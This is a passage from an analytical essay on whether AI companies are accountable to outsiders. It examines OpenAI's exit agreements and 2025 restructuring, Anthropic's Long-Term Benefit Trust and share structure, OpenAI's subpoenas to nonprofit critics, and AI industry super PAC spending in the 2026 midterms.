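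Staff questioned Altman and other executives at a meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested equity, and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) notes an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Senior staff are the most likely to have negotiated such terms, so some of the best-informed former employees may have remained bound.

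This episode fits Anderson's idea of private government more closely than the board dispute does, because OpenAI was regulating the speech of people it no longer employed, under rules they had no part in making. The episode also weakens Cowen's reply. Leaving protects people less if they lose equity they have already earned, and other workers learn less from a departure when the person who left can't explain it.

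Anthropic also asked some departing employees for silence, though OpenAI's penalty was unusually large. In the summer of 2024, an Anthropic co-founder said the company had never tied such promises to vested equity. It had, however, included them by default in its severance agreements, which companies typically offer to people they dismiss or lay off. He said Anthropic was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. He also described some past agreements as "unclear" about whether people could disclose the terms. A former employee replied that his agreement had explicitly barred him from disclosing them, and said that Anthropic had since released him.

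Start-ups commonly use both clauses in severance agreements, and a worker who refuses to sign loses some extra weeks of pay. A non-disparagement clause is therefore weak evidence that a developer is escaping accountability, but a threat to equity that people have already earned is rare enough to count as an indicator. The California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual".

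In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that stop employees from speaking about risks. Details of the exit terms at OpenAI and Anthropic have become public, but DeepMind has not published comparable details of its own.

### What whistleblower law protects in 2026

Unnamed OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the agreements. SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone, including private companies, from impeding a person's efforts to report possible securities violations to the agency. According to Whistleblower Network News, the whistleblowers said OpenAI had made no exception for disclosures to the SEC. They also alleged that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that they had to waive the rewards Congress created for informants.

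In July 2024 a lawyer for the whistleblowers said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency was investigating (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). On 1 August Senator Charles Grassley asked Altman to provide, within two weeks, the revised contracts, records of any employees' requests to speak to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations (Grassley 2024).

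The complaint had to treat the agreements as a securities problem because no federal law specifically addressed the dangers of AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, fills part of that gap.

| Law | What it protects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act and SEC Rule 21F-17 | Reports to the SEC of possible securities violations | Dangers that break no securities law |
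| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Reports of fraud or breaches of SEC rules, mainly at publicly traded companies | Most staff of private companies |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Giving trade secrets in confidence to an official or lawyer to report a suspected breach of law | The employee's job, and disclosures to the press |
| California's SB 53 | Reports by a developer's safety staff of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or of a breach of SB 53 | Staff who do not manage such risks, and disclosures to the press |

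SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop their safety staff from making these reports. Staff can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Engineers outside the safety team have to rely on California's older, general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not of dangerous conduct that is legal.

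Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 to protect AI workers who report security vulnerabilities or dangers as well as crimes, but Congress had not passed it by the end of the year. The European Union's general whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

Most of these laws protect people who go to officials. A journalist made the exit agreements public, and an employee who gave the same documents to the press in 2026 would still have little protection.

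### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI next wanted to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Its original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, opened a review in October 2024. Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, also reviewed the plan.

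Twelve former employees asked a federal court in April 2025 for permission to support part of Musk's case. According to Fortune (2025), they accused OpenAI in their brief of betraying the mission that had drawn them to the company. Their legal concern was that a promise of nonprofit control had helped OpenAI recruit staff and win public trust, and that managers were about to discard it. OpenAI defended the change, saying that it needed far more capital than donors could supply and that investors wanted ordinary shares. Musk's motives were more mixed, because he ran a competing developer.

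In May 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. Jennings and Bonta then negotiated the details until October, when both agreed not to object. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Department of Justice (2025) is unusually specific about which powers the nonprofit kept and the limits of those powers.

| Control the nonprofit kept | Limit on it |
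|---|---|
| It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Most of the same people can sit on both boards |
| It must approve a sale of the company, a change of mission and most new shares with votes for directors | It may choose to give up the special shares that carry this power |
| Its safety committee can halt the release of a model | Only the committee's chair has to stay off the company's board |
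| It can use the company's research, models and staff without paying | It has to need them reasonably for its mission |

On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee, can attend all the company's board meetings. The committee can stop a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

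The main weakness is that the boards overlap. At the outset, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and the agreements require only one more separate director within a year. The nonprofit can dismiss the company's directors, but its own directors would mostly be dismissing themselves. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the control "illusory", telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business. The 2023 board did try to impose its judgment by firing Sam Altman, but he was reinstated within days, which strengthens Weissman's complaint.

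The agreement mostly gives California rights to information. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a move of headquarters out of the state. Its directors must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and the company's senior staff must be available every quarter. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense and take disputes to a court in San Francisco. The agreement gives him no veto, so he would need a court order to block a change he opposed.

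The memorandum also records that OpenAI provides California with thousands of jobs and an economic benefit of more than $1 billion a year, and its first term keeps OpenAI's headquarters there. Keeping jobs and a headquarters is a legitimate aim for a state, but it has little to do with protecting a charity's assets. An official who wants a company to stay has something to lose by confronting it. This comes close to the standby control that Philip Pettit describes, even if nobody at OpenAI threatened to leave. Voters can at least judge the bargain because its terms are published, and both attorneys general are elected.

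Musk kept trying to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The trial still gave the public more sworn evidence about OpenAI's management than either the 2023 board or WilmerHale's summary had.

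### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, tried to solve the same problem without a charity in control. It is a public benefit corporation in which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects part of the board. Anthropic said in 2023 that the arrangement would insulate the five trustees from any financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the special class of shares that lets the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors.

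By October 2026 the Trust was entitled to elect four of the seven directors, one of whose seats was vacant. Later that month Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, under a structure that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, set out from the filing:

- The Trust holds one share, with no right to profits and no expiry date, which elects a majority of the board.
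- A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost everything else, including the directors the Trust does not choose.
- Public shareholders divide the other 49.9 per cent, however many shares they buy.

If most of the founders cannot agree, their share follows the split of the public vote. That share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, according to the filing, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

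Such control by founders is common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares. The founders' control is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is escaping accountability. The Trust is a much rarer arrangement, and its effect depends on whether the trustees would ever use their votes against the founders.

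凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, explains that the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice for one designated seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and put the matter to a vote of employees. Without that seat, the Trust would have three reliable votes out of seven, so employees could determine whether it has a majority in a serious dispute. OpenAI's staff also determined the outcome in 2023, but Anthropic's rules provide for an employee vote in advance.

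The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. They have their own reputations to protect and should find it easier than employees to oppose management. But they choose their own successors, and nobody outside the company can remove them. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), which carries Wall Street Journal reporting, calls the Trust opaque. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust agreement was still private in early October 2026. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and outsiders could not check how large that majority had to be.

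The Trust makes Anthropic's managers accountable to somebody, but not to the public. In Anderson's terms, the company's government remains private to everyone except its founders, trustees, directors and its staff, who have a say over one seat.

### How far outsiders constrained OpenAI

Anderson's critics could fairly reply that OpenAI's managers were never free to do as they pleased. Between 2023 and 2025, investors, employees and state officials all forced them to change their plans, a stronger check than most corporate boards provide.

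Investors had the most leverage but used it mainly to protect their investment. Microsoft's offer to Altman helped defeat the nonprofit board. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank reserved the right to invest much less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year, which pushed the company towards weakening the nonprofit. But Microsoft did not dictate all the terms. Fortune (2025) reported that it gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing under the final deal, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its services.

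Employees' ability to leave was a quick check on OpenAI's exit agreements, which the company abandoned within about a week of the first report. California law protects this ability by making most agreements not to join a competitor unenforceable. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has reportedly kept some staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year. But the people who leave over safety are also the most likely to have objected from inside. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, saying that products had taken priority over safety, and joined Anthropic. His departure warned outsiders but left OpenAI's management with one fewer senior critic.

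The attorneys general achieved the most for the public. They had a legal basis to intervene that legislators lacked, because Delaware law makes its attorney general the representative of a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Niko Kolodny had argued that a democratic state's control over workplaces makes private authority less troubling, and two elected officials used that control to keep OpenAI from discarding the nonprofit that oversaw it. They could do so only because OpenAI had started as a charity. Google and Meta have no nonprofit above them, so no attorney general could have demanded the same terms from either.

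## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics in 2025

Several nonprofits had been pressing officials to stop OpenAI's restructuring or attach conditions to it, and one was also working to pass SB 53, California's AI safety bill. In August 2025, OpenAI's lawyers began serving these groups with subpoenas for documents about their funders, contacts and campaigns.

The contestatory control that Philip Pettit describes depends on people who can gather information about a public decision and challenge it. Demands for documents do not in themselves influence such a decision, but a company that used them to make this work too expensive for its critics would be harder to hold accountable, even if it never approached an official.

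### How a subpoena to an outsider works

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. In American federal lawsuits, each side collects evidence before the trial in a stage called discovery, and can demand it from people who are not part of the case. A lawyer for either side can issue a subpoena without asking a judge first, but a recipient who ignores it can still be punished for contempt of court.

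Subpoenaed documents must be relevant to a claim or defence in the case, and the demand for them must be proportionate to what the case needs. Relevance is easy to show, since a document need not prove anything by itself. The proportionality requirement protects outsiders more, because the court considers the burden on them.

That burden is mostly lawyers' time. Suppose a small group has to review 5,000 emails and text messages, and its lawyer gets through 50 an hour at $400 an hour. The review takes 100 hours and costs $40,000, not counting any dispute over what the group has to hand over.

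A recipient can avoid much of this by sending a written objection, usually within 14 days. The other side then gets the documents only if a judge orders their release. The recipient can also ask a judge to narrow or cancel ("quash") the subpoena. Lawyers who issue a subpoena must take reasonable steps to avoid an undue burden, and a judge can make them pay the recipient's costs if they don't.

The First Amendment gives political groups some extra protection. *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) concerned a demand for a ballot campaign's internal messages. The federal appeals court that covers California held that if disclosing such messages would discourage people from taking part in politics, the side seeking them must show that they are highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere.

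### The lawsuit and the seven nonprofits

OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its defense against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Musk claimed that OpenAI had tricked him into giving it nearly $45 million by falsely promising to remain a nonprofit, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. In February 2025, during the case, he and other investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI.

OpenAI countersued Musk in April 2025, accusing him of a "relentless" campaign to take the company down, partly through attacks in the press (OpenAI, 2025). Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reported in mid-August that the judge had let these claims proceed. The counterclaims gave OpenAI a legal reason to ask who else had taken part in the alleged campaign.

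Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees, was among the first nonprofits OpenAI subpoenaed. OpenAI's lawyers served one subpoena on the group and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in early August, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). On 19 August, a process server came to the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) names five other recipients.

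| Nonprofit | What it had done | What is known of OpenAI's demands or suspicions |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments; worked on SB 53 | Nine requests, including all its funders and all documents on SB 53 |
| The Midas Project | Co-published *The OpenAI Files*; organised an open letter with over 10,000 signatures | All funders, with dates and amounts; documents on OpenAI's governance and investors |
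| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Campaigned against the restructuring | Documents on two other California bills, SB 1047 and AB 501 |
| Ekō | Ran a public campaign to keep the nonprofit's mission | Documents on OpenAI's governance |
| San Francisco Foundation | Asked the attorney general to protect the charity's assets | Links to Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Meta; anything on OpenAI's structure |
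| Future of Life Institute | Campaigns on large-scale risks from AI | "Quite broad" requests, according to the institute |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Opposed the move to a for-profit model | OpenAI suspected a link to Musk |

OpenAI subpoenaed Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, in August and the institute on 2 October. The total may be higher than seven, because lawyers don't normally file such subpoenas with the court and outsiders learn of them mainly when a recipient discloses them.

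### What OpenAI asked Encode

Calvin published a detailed account of his subpoena on 10 October 2025, after Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded by publishing the full list of requests, which the blogger thezvi transcribed in *OpenAI #15*.

Five of the nine requests concerned links to Musk, and two of these also covered Meta, Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk had helped found Encode, given it money or coordinated its advocacy. A sixth request covered the February bid and any other attempt to buy OpenAI.

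The other three did not depend on any link to Musk:

- documents showing all of Encode's funders, with the amount and date of each contribution
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any possible change to it
- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI

The list refers to "You" and Encode separately, so it probably comes from the subpoena to Calvin personally. He understood the SB 53 request to cover his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

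### Intimidation or a search for Musk's money

Calvin accused OpenAI of using "the pretext of their lawsuit against Elon Musk to intimidate their critics". He said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to its staff, and had no part in SB 53. He conceded that a subpoena to Encode's office about Musk might have been in good faith, but said that a demand for private messages about a bill legislators were still debating was not.

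Johnston similarly complained that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring. He said he would gladly have told the company that Musk did not fund him. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports his guess that OpenAI wanted to bury the group in paperwork just before the attorneys general decided. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said the foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. She called the subpoena a "fishing expedition" into the foundation's strategy.

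Kwon replied that OpenAI was defending itself against Musk, a competitor who wanted to damage it for his own financial benefit. He wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and that a safety group siding with Musk "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest against OpenAI. When people asked about The Midas Project, he said that several groups, some newly formed, had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring, which raised the same questions about money and coordination.

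Kwon said that requests for "all" documents, like the one about SB 53, are standard because lawyers then negotiate to narrow what the recipient has to produce. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* that the groups kept avoiding the question of who funded them, and that the public should know if their backers held stakes in OpenAI's competitors.

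OpenAI had some basis for its suspicions. Musk had approached Zuckerberg about financing the takeover, according to court filings reported by Fortune (2026), though neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed a letter of intent. Malay Mail reports that Musk's side said its discussions of the bid were mostly oral, which gave OpenAI a reason to look for evidence elsewhere. Musk had also given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015.

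The published evidence on the other groups is much thinner. OpenAI suspected the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity of ties to Musk partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. The Midas Project was an unlikely front for Musk because, as Futurism reports, it had publicly said that his management of xAI made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison".

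Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, pointed out that Encode's brief already included funding information. Kwon's complaint could still be accurate, since such briefs usually disclose who paid for the brief rather than everyone who supports the group. But Page said that The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had not filed a brief, so Kwon's point about joining Musk's case did not apply to them. Like Encode, though, they had campaigned against the restructuring. Page had worked with several of the groups and was not neutral, but court records can confirm who filed a brief.

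Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also publicly criticised the subpoenas. Writing in a personal capacity and "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", he said "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought the company could fight him with what was already public. He wrote that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", and that power goes wrong through many small, borderline choices that nobody objects to. Achiam compared the episode with the exit agreements of 2024, which OpenAI had quickly corrected. This time, Kwon defended the company's conduct as routine.

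Achiam's objection shows that OpenAI's staff could still criticise their managers openly, though he plainly thought doing so might harm him. It is not evidence of intent, because he didn't claim to know why the lawyers had drafted the requests so broadly.

The delivery of Calvin's subpoena attracted the most attention, because a sheriff's deputy brought it as Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner. This is poor evidence of intimidation. Kwon said that the law firm had used its usual vendor, that deputies often serve papers as a second job, and that someone had called Calvin in advance to arrange a time. Musk's side was no gentler, and its process servers and investigators tried 11 times to reach Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, before a judge let them use Federal Express.

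### No ruling, and what the subpoenas cost

No court appears to have ruled on the subpoenas served on the nonprofits themselves. Encode objected and refused to produce anything, and Calvin told Goldman that OpenAI had not responded since (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). OpenAI would have had to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, and there is no sign that it did. Kwon wrote on 10 October that discovery was closed and most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

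The most closely related rulings concern Musk's bid to buy OpenAI. In August, a judge who had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about the bid said the court was reconsidering after seeing "the scope of the discovery and potential discovery" that OpenAI was attempting. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further discovery into the offer and Meta's role in it for the time being. Calvin cited the court's criticism as support for his complaint. That criticism suggests that OpenAI was asking for too much, but no judge found that the company had tried to intimidate anyone.

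The known harm was limited. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer refused him, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Insurers avoid clients caught up in such disputes to protect themselves, and nothing suggests that OpenAI intended this result. Whatever the intent, a single lawsuit could close a one-person group that has no insurance.

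The subpoenas did not silence Johnston or Calvin. Johnston discussed them at length on a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*. Calvin spoke about his subpoena to the San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, for a September report. He told Goldman that, to keep attention on the merits of SB 53, he withheld much of the detail until Newsom signed the bill. The attorneys general won concessions from OpenAI that October.

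Any effect on other people would be harder to observe, because nobody can count the reports that groups decide not to write. *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former employees, who now know that a lawsuit could expose what they tell a watchdog. Some would have taken that risk soon after OpenAI released them from their promises not to criticise it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among several reasons nonprofit leaders are uneasy about the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company and has enormous assets. Groups that hope for its grants have another reason to be careful about criticising OpenAI.

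### Lawsuits meant to silence critics

The sociologist Penelope Canan and the law professor George Pring began studying lawsuits of this kind in the 1980s and named them strategic lawsuits against public participation, or SLAPPs. They collected more than 200 American cases in which someone had sued people for speaking to officials or campaigning on a public issue. Most of the defendants won, but it typically took about three years. A company can therefore lose and still get what it wanted if its critics spend those years paying lawyers. The win rate is only a rough guide, because critics who gave in at the first threatening letter would seldom appear in court records.

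Judges can rarely establish why somebody sued, so laws against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation) mostly rely on things a court can check. Under California's law, the defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show a reasonable chance of winning. If the plaintiff can't, the judge strikes out the claim and usually orders the plaintiff to pay the defendant's legal fees. A 2024 European Union directive instead lists signs of abuse, including excessive claims, multiple cases over similar matters and intimidation, and notes that abusive cases often exploit an imbalance of power.

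Musk's company X tested the California law when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published research critical of the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that the suit was about punishing the group for its speech.

Encode could not have used this remedy, because California's law lets a judge strike out a claim and OpenAI had only demanded documents from Encode. Another California provision awards legal fees to people who defeat certain subpoenas to identify anonymous internet users, but it does not cover a case like this. Recipients have to rely on the ordinary rules about burden and the First Amendment protection from *Perry*. These protections can work well. In 2013 a magistrate judge in San Francisco quashed a subpoena from the oil company Chevron to Amazon Watch, an environmental group that had campaigned against it over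 pollution in Ecuador. In 2024 an appeals court temporarily stopped X from obtaining donor records from Media Matters, a critic it had sued.

Chevron had done something similar before OpenAI, although the journalist Timothy Lee, quoted by thezvi, said that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company behaving as OpenAI did. Nobody has counted how often companies subpoena their critics, so a likelihood ratio for this tactic would be a guess.

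### Four features of legal coercion

Four features can help an outsider distinguish coercion from ordinary litigation: how broad the demands are, how relevant they are to the case, how large the target is and when the demands arrive. An outsider can check these without knowing what the company's managers intended.

The breadth of a subpoena can be measured by counting the requests that have no limit tied to the dispute. Three of the nine requests to Encode had no such limit. Kwon is right that lawyers often ask for everything and settle for less, so breadth matters less than whether OpenAI later narrowed its demand. OpenAI could have answered Encode's objection by dropping those three requests and keeping the other six, and it would have lost almost nothing. It did not reply, perhaps because it never much needed the documents, or because it accepted Encode's answer about Musk.

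The requests differ more sharply in relevance. Money from Musk would have mattered to OpenAI's counterclaims, so the questions about him had a proper purpose. Even the SB 53 request was partly defensible, because secretly promoting the bill could have been part of Musk's alleged campaign. But OpenAI asked for everything Encode had on the bill, when it could have asked only about Musk's involvement. Fortune (2026) reports that by the trial, Musk's allegations had narrowed to unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, neither of which depended on what Encode had told legislators. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see the relevance of even the funding questions, given how speculative the links to Musk were. That seems too strict for Encode, which had entered the case on Musk's side, but fair for The Midas Project.

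A subpoena is a heavier burden for a small organization than for a large one. Johnston said The Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year, so the hypothetical $40,000 review would have taken more than half of its income. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time. It also subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, which can afford lawyers, so it was not simply picking the weakest opponents. Grimmelmann suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees. Such an offer would remove most of the harm to a small target, and it is easy to check whether a company has made one.

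The timing of the subpoenas looks bad for OpenAI but is weak evidence of a political motive. The August subpoenas arrived while legislators were debating SB 53 and the attorneys general were reviewing the restructuring. But that was also around the time the judge allowed the counterclaims and about two months before Kwon said discovery was closed, so the court's schedule explains the dates equally well. The October subpoena to the Future of Life Institute came after Newsom had signed the bill, so it can't have been meant to stop it. Timing would be stronger evidence if a company served subpoenas when nothing in the lawsuit required them, or withdrew them as soon as a vote was over.

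The demand for everything on SB 53 is the strongest piece of evidence of coercion, because OpenAI's stated purpose explains only part of it. Lee offered a plausible alternative explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That would make the request careless rather than calculated, but Kwon defended it after reading it, when he could have disowned it. Legislators working on the bill could not have weighed any of this, because the full list of requests became public only after SB 53 was law. The San Francisco Standard had reported on the subpoenas in September, but described them as questions about Musk and Zuckerberg.

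## AI super PACs and the 2026 midterm elections

AI investors and executives tried to influence which legislators were elected in the 2026 midterms by giving money to super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PAC advertising is legal, and most of it appears in public filings within a day or two. Voters also decide the outcome, which makes an election one of the better places to contest a company's influence. It is harder to tell whether the money changes what legislators do between elections.

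### The model from the crypto industry

The AI groups copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes Fairshake's method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who want stricter rules and giving money to allies in both parties. In early 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, who lost her primary. That autumn crypto groups spent $40 million on the Ohio Senate race, in which Sherrod Brown, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, lost his seat. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, writes that Fairshake took credit almost at once, saying "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate".

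Attacking one politician costs little compared with the influence it might bring. A hypothetical $100 million fund divided equally among the 535 members of Congress would be about $187,000 each, too little to frighten most of them. If the fund instead spent $10 million to defeat one member, the other 534 would have a reason to avoid the subject, and the remaining $90 million would make the threat of similar spending against them believable.

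Fairshake also gives smaller sums to candidates who are going to win anyway, which earns goodwill and raises its success rate. After the 2026 elections, its spokesman claimed winners in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A super PAC's win rate therefore reflects its choice of races more than its power over voters.

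### Who pays for the two networks

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, began in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. According to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), the group says that it supports AI regulation but that Congress should take the lead. One of its founders, Josh Vlasto, was previously a spokesman for Fairshake. Leading the Future pays for election advertising through two other super PACs, American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats.

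Public First started some months later to counter it. The network consists of the nonprofit Public First Action and several super PACs, and campaigns for stronger safeguards. Its best-known backer, Anthropic, wants independent testing of the most capable models, civil penalties for unsafe practices and a way for governments to block a dangerous release (Anthropic, 2026).

The largest disclosed gifts to both networks came from a few companies and individuals. The figures for Leading the Future come from a complaint that the watchdog Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed in May.

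| Donor | Amount | Whose money | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | $50 million | Company | Leading the Future |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, its founders | $25 million each | Personal | Leading the Future |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | $12.5 million each | Personal | Leading the Future |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | $100,000 | Company | Leading the Future |
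| Anthropic | $40 million | Company | Public First Action |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | $1 million | Personal | Public First |

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a larger total of over $180 million, which combines gifts from companies with gifts from their executives and investors. The distinction between the two matters because federal law bars government contractors from contributing to federal campaigns but lets their executives give their own money. OpenAI and Anthropic both had agreements with the Pentagon. OpenAI is not in the complaint's list of donors, so counting only company money would have missed $25 million from its president and his wife.

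Brockman's gift still can't simply count as OpenAI's, but his colleagues did not treat it as purely private either, since he felt the need to discuss it with them. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told staff he had no plans to give the same amount again. Later in October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Meta spent more directly, putting tens of millions of dollars of company money into its own super PACs for state elections.

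Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) describes a conventional PAC that gives directly to candidates and takes voluntary contributions from Anthropic's employees, which the law caps at $5,000 per person a year. Many large corporations run a PAC like this, so having one is very weak evidence that a developer is accumulating illegitimate political power.

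### The limits on Anthropic's gifts

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic had barred the group from using the first gift to influence federal elections, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed in April. Journalists had widely assumed that the gift would pay for election advertisements. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on contributions by contractors. In its July announcement, Anthropic said that neither gift could be used to influence an election for any federal, state or local office.

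The restriction limits how the group can use the money, but the money can still help with elections indirectly. Transformer explains that election campaigning cannot be the primary activity of a nonprofit like Public First Action, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must stay below half of the group's spending. If such a group spends $30 million from unrestricted donors, it has to keep its election spending below $15 million. If a company also gives it $40 million for education only, and the group spends that too, it can use the whole $30 million on elections, because that is 43 per cent of the $70 million total.

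Educational advertising can also come close to campaigning. Public First Action ran an ad saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him. The ad did not tell anyone how to vote, so it doesn't necessarily count as political activity under tax rules.

Transformer adds that Public First gained from the confusion. For two months politicians could believe that Anthropic's money was supporting candidates who favoured regulation, and neither Anthropic nor the group corrected them. A fund can therefore influence politicians even while its owners cannot spend it on elections, and an outsider who looks only at recorded spending will miss that influence.

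Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported at the end of June that Anthropic had given the group only its initial $20 million. The public can't identify most of the donors who gave the other $60 million or so, because nonprofits of this type don't have to name them. Leading the Future has a similar nonprofit, Build American AI.

### New York's 12th District

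Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its main target. Its advertisements attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company whose software immigration authorities use, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's donors. Bores says he left Palantir over its work for those authorities.

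Anthropic-linked super PACs and Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, then spent heavily on Bores's side. Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, by 39 per cent to 35.

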